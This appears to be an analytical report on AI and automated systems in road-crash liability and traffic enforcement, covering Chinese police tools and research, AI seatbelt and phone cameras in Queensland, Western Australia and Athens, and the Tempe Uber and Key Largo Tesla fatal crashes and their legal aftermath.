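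Some driver assistance systems switch off a second before impact, and the manufacturer can then blame the driver. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that lets an injured person claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller if a vehicle defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm. *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (National Business Daily, 2026) says the opinion may end that tactic. That seems optimistic, because the claimant still has to establish a defect, and the company may hold the records that might reveal one. Police powers to obtain those records could help if the officer can interpret them or knows someone who can.

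### What police already use AI for

Police in Dongguan, Guangdong province, have gone furthest with automation among the forces described in the ministry's magazine. In February 2025 a car hit a bicycle there and seriously injured the rider. A motorcycle officer walked once around the scene with a phone, filming the blood, the scratches on the road, the resting positions, the brake marks and the car's gear and lights. The officer uploaded the film and had the car moved. Software then picked out frames, built a measurable 3D model, recognised the cars and lane markings, and produced a scaled drawing. Work at the scene took ten minutes, compared with about an hour under the old method.

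Here AI replaces the tape measure and the sketch, and the investigating officer still decides what the measurements mean. Police in Suzhou use drones for similar work on elevated roads, where they can photograph a minor crash in 60 seconds and use the drone's loudspeaker to tell the drivers to move. The magazine's February 2026 issue lists short battery life and too few trained pilots among the limits of police drones.

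The closest thing to automated fault-finding in the magazine is a proposal from three members of the Shanxi provincial traffic police. They want colleagues to turn closed cases into structured text that the language model DeepSeek can search. For a new crash, the model would suggest what to look for at the scene, write questions for the drivers, point out gaps in their first answers and draft an analysis of the causes. Officers would use this analysis for reference.

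The Shanxi team have a good reason for wanting a searchable library of past cases. They describe a hit-and-run in which police spent almost a year looking for a small car because of a witness's description. One of the team then noticed that the victim's position and the marks on the road closely matched an earlier case involving an articulated lorry, and found the suspect vehicle on camera within half an hour. A library could help officers who never saw the earlier case make the same connection.

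The proposal's plan for handling disputes is less convincing. Drivers who dispute a finding would query the same library to see how it analyses similar crashes, and the team expect this to reduce complaints. But if the model helped to draft the finding, its agreement is little evidence that the finding is correct, and a driver might mistake it for an independent opinion.

Drivers are already consulting AI about fault on their own. In October 2026 a driver in Shanghai ran into a car that had braked to avoid a hazard, asked a chatbot who was at fault, and told the officer to study the traffic rules again, according to Xinhua's *离谱！男子追尾后拿AI质疑交警* (2026). Several people have challenged Xia, the Wuhu officer, in this way. He objects that a chatbot's answer is based only on the driver's account, while police also have the damage, brake marks and surveillance video. In a case before a court in Wuhan's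 Caidian district, a man who had injured someone while travelling the wrong way refused to pay because of AI advice that the two sides' losses cancelled out. He paid after the judge explained right of way.

Xia's objection is fair, but it applies to any decision based on one-sided evidence, including one made by an officer on a video call if the only pictures came from one driver's phone.

### Two automated proposals

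Researchers have gone further than the police. Chen, Lu and Zhong (2024), in *An Autonomous Intelligent Liability Determination Method for Minor Accidents*, set out to remove people from minor crashes altogether. Their method works in three stages:

1. An object detector, YOLOv8, finds the vehicles in a video, and a filter follows them from frame to frame.
2. A second program estimates how each part of the image moves between frames, which is called optical flow. A classifier uses this motion to decide whether there was a collision.
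3. The system extracts key frames and sends them to GPT-4 Vision, which assigns liability. The system also produces a report.

The design saves computation because simpler stages screen the video and GPT-4 Vision processes only a few frames. But each stage depends on the one before, so GPT-4 Vision can't assess a lane change that an earlier stage left out.

The tests of car detection were much stronger than the tests of fault decisions. In their replies to peer reviewers, Chen, Lu and Zhong report that the detector worked in cloudy, rainy, sunny and night-time footage. The collision clips came from the internet. To test the fault decisions, they compared the model's verdicts with the reported outcomes of the crashes. After a reviewer asked about incomplete evidence, they added a test with missing key frames and hidden vehicles. They also examined how a subjective written account changed the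 verdict, the weakness Xia complains about.

Their abstract gives no accuracy figure for fault, yet claims that the method works without manual intervention, "ensuring both objectivity and fairness". Removing the officer doesn't ensure either, because a system can be wrong in the same direction every time. Showing that it is fair would take a large set of police findings, broken down by type of crash and road user. The replies also stress that the collision detector misses few crashes, but it could still raise false alarms, which were a problem for AITP too. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced the preview model several times.

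Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AMFormer-based framework for accident responsibility attribution*, trained AMFormer, a neural network, to learn how the recorded features of a crash combine, including its time and location. It performs multi-label classification, so it can assign several labels to one crash. On real-world crash data it reached 93.46% accuracy and an F1 score of 93%, higher than the other models they tried.

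The meaning of these high scores depends on the labels. Wang and colleagues criticise police investigations and witness accounts as subjective. But if the labels came from police findings, the 93% score measures how well the model reproduces those findings. The mix of cases also matters, because routine crashes can raise the overall score, as they did for the Michigan classifier.

AMFormer does offer an explanation with each prediction, using a method called SHAP. It splits a prediction into contributions from the inputs:

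prediction = average prediction + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

Suppose the model gives drivers a 40% chance of main responsibility on average. For one driver, travelling the wrong way adds 45 percentage points and darkness adds 5, which makes 90%. An officer can see that the model relied on the direction of travel, and can check whether the driver was going the wrong way. The contributions explain only how the model reached its output, so they don't show what caused the crash.

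### Faster clearance and thinner evidence

The case for speed is mostly about the next crash. Zhou Wenhui of the ministry's road safety research centre cites research that each extra minute a crash scene remains on a main road raises the chance of a secondary crash by 2.8%. If that increase compounds, a scene that lasts an hour carries about four times the risk of one that lasts ten minutes:

1.028⁵⁰ ≈ 4

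So the gain in Dongguan could be large, although the city's published results cover time saved and not secondary crashes avoided. The gain in Beijing is smaller. Remote handling there clears the road in 3.8 minutes, 60% less time than waiting for an officer, which implies a saving of just under six minutes. On the same assumption, that cuts the risk of a secondary crash by about 15%.

The safety gain comes from recording the scene and moving the cars, and the road is usually clear by the time the Beijing officer decides fault. Deciding remotely saves the officer a journey and the drivers a wait, which is useful in a city with 1,600 such crashes a day, but it doesn't prevent a second collision. When the facts are disputed, the police could clear the road just as quickly and still send someone or call the drivers in.

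A remote officer misses whatever the camera doesn't show. She can ask a driver to film a headlight, but she can't smell alcohol, and she may not know about a faint tyre mark ten metres back or a shopkeeper who saw the crash. The driver holding the phone also has a stake in what the officer sees. A 3D model lets a colleague take a measurement months later that nobody thought of at the time, but it contains only what the person with the phone walked past. In Dongguan, about four in five members of the motorcycle team are auxiliaries rather than police officers, so their training matters a great deal.

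The draft sets no condition under which a remote officer must stop and send a colleague. An obvious one would be that the drivers disagree about the order of events and no recording shows it.

### Review by the higher authority

A party who disagrees with a finding can ask the traffic police one level up to review it. The 2018 changes extended this right to findings made under the simplified procedure, so it covers remote decisions too. The current rules allow three days from delivery to request a review, and the missing signature could cause a driver to miss that deadline. A signature shows that she has seen the finding, even if she disagrees with it, whereas a message on a phone can go unread for three days.

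Under the draft, the higher authority must order a new investigation and finding in five situations:

- the main facts are unclear
- the main evidence is insufficient
- the police applied the law wrongly
- the division of responsibility is inappropriate
- the police broke the legal procedure in a way that may have affected the finding

It may uphold the finding despite smaller defects, such as a procedural slip, some unclear facts or weak evidence. The original police unit must first correct or explain the defect, the conclusion must still hold, and the review decision must record the correction. According to the ministry's explanatory note, such cases would no longer go back for a new investigation.

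This is reasonable for a wrong date or a missing photograph. It is riskier when combined with the changes to evidence, because the draft would let officers collect less at the scene and let reviewers forgive more gaps. Sometimes the whole dispute can be over whether a fact is one of the "main" facts. In a rear-end crash, for example, the time between the lane change and the impact may look like a detail even when it reverses the finding.

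If the higher authority orders a new investigation, the original unit carries it out. The draft would require that unit to get higher-level approval before issuing its new finding. This is a real check, but a weaker one than California's rule for insurers, which requires a different person to make the new decision.

Dongguan reports that none of the 800 or so crashes it handled through fast clearance went to review. This may be because the work was good, or because nobody was likely to contest these cases. To find out, the city could have officers from another district reassess a random sample of the 3D models and films without seeing the original grades.

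## Cameras that judge drivers in Queensland, Western Australia and Athens

The cameras in this section detect offences such as holding a phone or wearing a seatbelt incorrectly, usually when nobody has crashed. This report includes them because people check far more AI readings of driver behaviour from these cameras than from any crash system described so far, and some governments have published the counts. The cameras also capture phone use, which police seldom record after a crash.

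In all three places, software flags possible offences and people decide whether to fine the driver. Those people rejected between 17% and 95% of the cases they examined, depending on the place and the stage. These figures mostly aren't error rates for the software.

### Who checks an image in Queensland

Queensland's cameras photograph the front seats of every passing vehicle. The state started using them in July 2021, sent warning letters for three months and began issuing fines that November. Acusensus developed the cameras, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

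Lawmakers also changed the phone offence to suit a camera. The ban on using a phone held in the hand became a ban on having one in the hand or resting on any part of the body, even if it is switched off, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), written by the consultancy IIS Partners. A still photograph can show where a phone is much more reliably than it can show whether the driver is using it. No similar change could settle a question of reasonable care like the one in Beaumont, which is one reason an AI system can flag phone offences more easily than it can divide fault for a crash.

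An image passes through these steps:

1. Software on the camera assesses it for a possible phone or seatbelt offence. If there is none, the system deletes the image.
2. A person at the vendor checks each flagged image, which an automated crop has stripped of irrelevant details. The vendor deletes the images that its staff reject.
3. Two officers at the Queensland Revenue Office, which administers the fines, examine what is left and decide whether to issue one.
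4. The recipient gets a copy of the photographs and can pay, name another driver, ask for a review or go to court.

The law requires an authorised officer to decide on the offence before a fine goes out, so the software can't fine anyone by itself.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024, from which the shares follow:

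| Stage | Examined | Passed on | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Revenue Office officers | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 83% |

That is one fine for about every 1,830 assessments. The software can check one photograph for both phone and seatbelt offences, so 208.4 million isn't a count of vehicles. The vendor's figures count assessments while the Revenue Office's count potential offences, which may make the vendor's staff look slightly stricter than they were. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew.

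The vendor's staff rejected about 95% of the images the software sent them. The software's job is to reduce the number of images people have to review, but a rejection rate this high would be a serious problem if it issued fines. Its developers can adjust how sensitive it is. A more sensitive filter misses fewer real offences but sends people more harmless images. According to the Audit Office, the high number of vendor reviews lets people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves.

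If every flag that didn't lead to a fine counts as a mistake, the software was wrong in 96% of its flags but in only 1.2% of its assessments across the same 2.6 million images. The first percentage is high mainly because offences are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms among law-abiding drivers produces far more flags than the offenders do.

The vendor's staff reject about 19 in 20 images, so rejection becomes routine. The Revenue Office's officers, by contrast, see only images that the software and a person have already passed, and they accept five in six. They would probably accept most of these images whether or not they looked closely. They rejected about 23,000 cases, so the last check is more than a formality, but that figure doesn't show how many bad cases they missed.

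The state could find out by mixing images with known answers into the officers' queue. IIS Partners recommended in 2022 that the department analyse the accuracy of its final quality check over time. By May 2024 the quality checks were in place, but nobody had done the analysis.

### Offences in the deleted images

If the software finds no possible offence, it excludes the image from further analysis and the system deletes it, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Deletion protects the privacy of a very large number of people who did nothing wrong, but it also destroys the evidence of any offence the software missed.

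The software set aside about 205.7 million assessments in 2024, so even a tiny rate of missed offences would matter:

| Discarded assessments that showed an offence | Missed offences | Share of offences that led to a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,100 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,600 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 206,000 | 36% |

These rates are hypothetical, and the last column assumes that every fine was correct and that the reviewers rejected no real offences. All three rows fit the published figures equally well, so the cameras may be catching nearly every offender or missing most of them.

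A missed offence doesn't by itself punish anyone unfairly. But if the software misses more offences when, say, the driver's shirt is dark, people who behave the same way face different chances of a fine. Missed offences also make the number of fines a poor guide to how many people hold a phone while driving.

The state could settle this by keeping a random sample of unflagged images just long enough for a person to examine them. A sample of 200,000 would add about 7% to the vendor's yearly reviews. Reviewers would find roughly two, 20 or 200 offences in the three scenarios above, which is enough to distinguish them. The loss of privacy would be modest if the same automated cropping applies and the vendor deletes the sample promptly. The department already compares the software's results with human assessments every week, but the Audit Office did not publish the results or say whether the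 comparison includes unflagged images.

In February 2025 the MP Michael Berkman asked Queensland's transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, for the rates of false positives and false negatives and the share of fines that drivers had successfully contested. In his answer to *Question on Notice No. 81* (Queensland Parliament, 2025), Mickelberg gave no figures and referred the matter to the Treasurer, whose portfolio includes the officers who issue the fines. But Mickelberg's department holds the contract with the vendor, and that contract sets accuracy targets, so the department should have been able to answer at least the part about the software.

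### What the auditors found

The Audit Office reported in September 2025 that the department had many sensible controls. Besides the human reviews and weekly audits, these included quarterly performance meetings with the vendor, an oversight board and clear roles for staff.

However, the department hadn't completed a full ethical risk assessment, which state policy had required for a year. It had relied mainly on privacy assessments, which covered only some of the same issues. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. The Audit Office concluded that the department was not effectively identifying and managing some aspects of the ethical risks. The department agreed to the recommendations.

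WhichCar reported that Mickelberg defended the programme by saying its governance arrangements were "well-positioned" to manage ethical risks. The auditors had used almost the same words, but added that the department hadn't checked whether those arrangements covered all the risks.

The audit examined governance, and the auditors published no accuracy test of their own, so it doesn't show that Queensland fined the wrong people. A missing risk assessment could mean that nobody has looked for certain problems, or only that the paperwork is late. Rechecking a small sample of images behind issued fines, with reviewers who didn't know the original decisions, would have been more useful to drivers than another finding about policy.

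### Athens and the 90% error rate

Greece's AI cameras began operating in January 2026 and soon gained a very bad reputation. Experts cited in the Greek newspaper To Vima estimated that 90 to 95% of the violations the cameras recorded were incorrect.

The cameras recorded about 13,000 alleged violations in the Athens region between early April and mid-May, and officers reviewed roughly 5,500 of them, according to another report in To Vima. These figures come from one traffic police unit. The review takes place before any penalty notice goes out.

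| Outcome | Cases | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 400 | 7% |
| Speeding cases rejected for lack of a legal basis | 3,800 | 69% |
| Phone, seatbelt and similar cases that officers' checks contradicted | 1,300 | 24% |

The officers therefore rejected 93%, but most of those rejections don't show that the software misread anything. The speeding detections relied on a car's average speed between two camera points, and police officials argue that current law provides no clear basis for this. The method is physically sound, because a car that covers two kilometres in one minute averages 120 km/h and must have reached at least that speed at some moment. With accurate clocks and distances, the system could be right about all 3,800 drivers, and police could still lack the legal basis to fine any of them.

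If legislators provided a legal basis and the measurements were accurate, about 4,200 of the 5,500 detections would be valid. The share upheld would rise from 7% to 76% without any change to the software.

Leaving out the speeding cases gives a fairer picture of how well the cameras read images:

1,300 / (1,300 + 400) = 76% rejected

This assumes that none of the 400 upheld cases was a speeding case. If 200 of them were, the share rejected would be 1,300 out of 1,500, or 87%, so 76% is the lowest figure that fits the published numbers. In one case the system reported a passenger without a seatbelt in a car that had no passenger. It failed to detect seatbelts obscured by dark clothing, reflections or scarves. It also mistook vaping devices for phones, and a driver scratching their head for someone making a call. Police also said that it could be too sensitive about red lights and could fail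 to recognise that an officer was directing traffic.

The 76% describes only flagged cases. Nobody can work out how often the software wrongly flagged a law-abiding driver without knowing how many vehicles passed the cameras. Measured by flagged cases alone, Queensland's software does worse, since 96% of its flags led to no fine, but the vendor's staff remove nearly all of those before an officer sees them. The police in Athens seem to have received the detections without that earlier check.

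Officers had reviewed fewer than half of the 13,000 cases, and it isn't clear how they chose which ones to review. One To Vima report describes all 1,300 contradicted cases as phone offences, while the other includes seatbelt and similar offences.

The lawyer Trifonas Tsoumanis has a different objection, that AI cameras "lack leniency". A driver can explain an emergency involving a child to an officer at the roadside, but not to a camera. He also worries that drivers accused through such a system will find it hard to prove their innocence. The transport expert Stavros Konstantinidis considers the cameras necessary and thinks the problems mainly concern offences inside the car, where shadows and camera angles matter. The police figures fit his view, but even a perfectly clear picture would not show that a driver was dealing with an emergency.

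The police review stopped 1,300 apparently wrong accusations from becoming fines, but it may not last. Authorities planned to have hundreds of cameras in the Athens area by June, and police officials said that checking every image could become impractical if the network produced thousands of cases a day. But the vendor's staff in Queensland check about 7,400 images a day, so keeping the review depends mostly on money and staff. If the rejection rate stayed the same and Greece dropped the review, at least three in four fines for phones, seatbelts and similar offences would be wrong.

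### Western Australia's withdrawn fines

In Western Australia, at least two independent human adjudicators also review each image that the software flags as a possible offence before a fine goes out, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. As in Queensland, the system permanently deletes images in which it finds no possible offence. Fines for phone and seatbelt offences began on 8 October 2025.

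Over the next six months the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines, worth over 29 million Australian dollars. Drivers appealed against 3,381 of them, and the Department of Transport withdrew about 2,050, Bunch reported for the news agency AAP in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. Two people had already approved the image behind each withdrawn fine.

Supporters and critics each have a percentage to quote:

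- 3.9% of all seatbelt fines (2,050 of about 53,000) ended in withdrawal
- 61% of appeals (2,050 of 3,381) succeeded

The 61% almost certainly overstates the share of fines that were wrong, because drivers who appeal are more likely to have a good case than those who pay. The 3.9% leaves out bad fines among the 94% that nobody challenged. If one in 20 of those unchallenged fines deserved withdrawal, that would be another 2,500, more than the state withdrew on appeal.

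The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, interprets the low figure more generously. Smy's *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras* reports his argument that most people accept the fine and realise they were doing the wrong thing. Many surely do, but some people will pay the average fine of about 550 dollars to avoid a slow dispute, even if they think they are innocent.

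The withdrawals also don't show how often the software or the adjudicators misread an image, because the state had other reasons to withdraw fines. Whitby said that it had waived some for people caught several times in quick succession, before they knew about the cameras. In those cases the image can be clear and the driver guilty, but the state decided that another fine would be unfair. That seems right, since a fine can't change someone's behaviour before it reaches them.

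Cases involving passengers are harder. The law makes the driver responsible for passengers' seatbelts, so an accurate image of a badly worn belt is enough for a fine. Whitby expressed some sympathy for drivers, who need to look at the road and not at the person beside them. A photograph also captures only an instant, so it can't show whether the passenger had the belt under an arm for the whole journey or for two seconds while reaching for something.

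The state doesn't appear to have published how many of the 2,050 fell into each group, so "2,050 AI errors" and "the system works" are both guesses. The adjudicators may have done their job well if most withdrawals were for repeat fines. But if most were for belts correctly fastened under a dark jacket, both adjudicators missed the fastened belt in more than a thousand cases. A second adjudicator helps much less with such images, because whatever misleads the first is likely to mislead the second.

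### From the April appeals to the December cameras

When the withdrawals became public in April 2026, Whitby said the Road Safety Commissioner would review infringements across the state, including those from AI cameras. The review's results do not appear to have been published by early December.

In September the dispute moved to the courts. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (Freeman, 2026) says police prosecutors had abandoned hundreds of contested cases because there was "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction. Julie Freeman is the opposition's road safety spokesperson, so she has a political interest in the story. She asked in parliament how many cases prosecutors had dropped and what was wrong with the evidence, and says the minister declined to answer because the question was complex.

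Hundreds of dropped cases wouldn't necessarily mean hundreds of innocent drivers, because a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt and an official can usually issue a fine on less. In Queensland, the officer needs only a reasonable belief that someone committed the offence. An image with a blurred seatbelt might be enough for a fine but not for a conviction. But if that happens often, the adjudicators are approving images that can't support a contested fine, and the state should tell them so.

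Freeman's strongest point is that the people who had already paid may have had the same evidence against them as drivers whose cases the prosecutors dropped. They lost their money because they didn't object.

Meanwhile, Western Australia added fixed cameras on the Mitchell Freeway in June 2026, and its government now lists ten mobile camera trailers, up from eight. For six months, drivers caught by the new freeway cameras with a phone or an incorrectly worn seatbelt got a caution instead of a fine, though speeding fines applied from the start. The caution period addresses the problem of people collecting several fines before the first letter arrives, but not the problems with passengers or unclear images.

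Four fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines on 1 December. The day before, Ross Taylor of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group called the technology "robo-debt on wheels" in 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026). Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated income calculations to demand repayment of debts that many welfare recipients didn't owe. Taylor complained that the cameras punish "very human things", such as a passenger handing a dummy to a baby or letting the shoulder strap slip for a moment while still buckled in.

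The comparison with Robodebt is unfair in one respect, because at least two people look at each image before the state demands money. It is stronger for appeals, because in both cases the recipient has to notice the mistake, gather an explanation and persuade the agency.

Taylor also pointed out that the cameras had produced about 85,000 fines even though 98% of people in the state wear seatbelts. These figures are consistent, because 2% of a very large number of journeys is still a large number. The state government says that 20% of people killed in crashes over the past five years weren't wearing a seatbelt. That is a good reason to enforce the rule, but a weaker reason to fine a driver because a passenger's buckled belt slipped for a few seconds, since the figure is about people who wore no belt.

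The fines may have changed behaviour, as Whitby claims. If Taylor's 85,000 and the 53,000 from April both count seatbelt fines, monthly fines fell from nearly 9,000 to just over 4,000. More drivers may be checking their belts, but the adjudicators may also have become more lenient after the appeals. Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) gives a much higher total, 300,000 drivers fined in 12 months, without a breakdown. That total probably includes speeding and phone fines. These totals don't measure how many lives the cameras saved. That would require comparing deaths and injuries with and without the cameras.

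### What a second look at the picture can't fix

Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) records a hearing on the Queensland audit at which the MP Mark Boothman called transport law "very black and white" and suggested that this made it easier for AI to apply. He is partly right, because the phone rule was rewritten so that a photograph could show whether a driver had broken it, and people are good at noticing when the software has mistaken a vape for a phone. But other problems arise even when everyone interprets the photograph correctly.

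| Problem | Example | What someone checking the image can do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image | A seatbelt that blends into a dark shirt | Reject it, if the picture is clear enough |
| No legal basis | Average-speed cases in Athens | Reject it, if they know the law |
| Brief movement | A passenger reaching for a dropped toy | See the belt out of place, but not for how long |
| Exemption | A passenger with a medical reason not to wear a belt | Usually nothing, because they don't know who the passenger is |
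| Repeat fines | Several fines before the first notice arrives | Nothing, unless the driver's other cases are on the screen |
| Wrong penalty | Double demerit points for a first offence | Nothing, because the mistake comes after the image check |

In 2023 Queensland found that a "design fault" had given 1,842 drivers double demerit points over passengers' seatbelts, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*. The officers could have been right about all 1,842 photographs, so having a third officer check them wouldn't have helped. Testing the penalty rules on a few sample drivers might have revealed the fault before it affected anyone.

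Queensland relies on the vehicle's registered operator, who receives the notice, to identify exemptions. The department decided not to hide passengers' faces on the notices because the operator needs to recognise the passenger and check whether an exemption applies. This is sensible because the operator knows more than the officer does, but it works only if the operator reads the notice, knows about exemptions and replies.

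An agency should record the reason for each successful appeal and then look for other fines with the same problem. Repeat fines would be the easiest place to start. The dates on file show which drivers committed a second offence before their first notice could have reached them, so Western Australia could find and refund those who never appealed.

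## The human supervisor in court after Tempe and Key Largo

A person who supervises a car may have two seconds to react, while a person who checks an AI camera's photograph can look at it for as long as the employer allows. In two fatal US crashes, the person supervising the car was looking down instead of at the road. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, only the supervisor was convicted. After the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, a jury held both the supervisor and the carmaker responsible, and the company owes about $243 million unless its appeal succeeds.

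### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

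The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
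| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
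| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it couldn't detect that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing that way.

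The software was designed to delay braking. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 g, it waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over, and it didn't alert the operator during that second. If it still couldn't prevent the crash within its braking limit, it sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy,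 the car also avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

This left emergency braking to Vasquez, and the car alerted her a fifth of a second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The car's inward-facing camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs contain no record of this. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

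### What the dark video hid

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it would have been hard for either a human or an automated driver to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir had watched the car's video and thought Uber was probably not at fault. In the forward-facing footage, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact.

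Police tested this three days later, at the same hour and under the same lighting. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, held a bicycle near the median. A colleague approaching in the crash car reported seeing the officer from 637 feet (194 metres). The test made the officer easier to spot, because the colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. But NTSB investigators who visited at night also found the road much brighter than it looked in the video.

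They judged that an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact. From there, by their estimate, the driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. This looks cautious. With the formula for skid marks and the 0.92 g of braking that police measured on that road, a car travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s) stops in

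19.7² / (2 × 0.92 × 9.81) ≈ 21.5 metres

That leaves more than 52 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice her and react. The investigators seem to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the time remaining, although a braking car covers less ground each second.

The video would have supported a different conclusion. If Herzberg had become visible only two seconds before impact, the car would have been about 38 metres away, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to brake would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Moir's reasoning was therefore sound given the video, but the video made the road look darker than it was when Vasquez was driving. The same clip would mislead a vision-language model, and also a person who checked the model's answer against the clip alone.

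### One conviction

In June 2018 Tempe police concluded that Vasquez could have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

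Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil court decided whether the company had been negligent. Employers are ordinarily liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so Uber could have been liable for Vasquez's negligence. A court might also have assigned some fault to Herzberg, because Arizona law required her to yield and a blood test found a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicated impairment.

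The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but its findings about Uber are at least as damaging. The company originally put two people in each car. About five months before the crash, it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. In less than a year, those infrequent checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so Uber knew that its final safeguard, the operator, sometimes failed in the way Vasquez did.

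Herzberg's family could not have used these findings directly to prove negligence, because federal law bars NTSB crash reports from evidence in civil damages cases. They would have had to establish the same facts through witnesses and company records.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S home on the night of 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot is driver assistance, so McGee was still the driver. He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

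Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts, most of which were undisputed before trial, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also knew that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

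Other facts were unfavourable to Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane county road.

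McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

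### The crash data Tesla could not find

The jury nearly didn't see the evidence of what the car had detected. After a crash, a Tesla sends the company a "snapshot" of what its sensors detected and what its computer did. An event data recorder could have shown that McGee was accelerating, but not that the car had detected the Tahoe.

Starting in May 2023, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla produced some video and logs but maintained that it had never received the snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it after the crash to Tesla, which had held it ever since.

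The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it, and asked Bloom to enter judgment against the company without a trial. She refused. She found in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that Tesla had searched negligently but had not wilfully withheld evidence, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* refers to an October 2025 sanction for "willful" violations in this case, which doesn't match Bloom's April order and seems to come from a different lawsuit.

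Even on Bloom's more charitable reading, the claimants needed more than five years, their own experts and physical access to the car's computers to learn what the car had detected. Most people in a dispute with an insurer have none of these.

### Careless people and defective products

Negligence is about conduct, and McGee had admitted nearly everything needed to show that he had not taken reasonable care.

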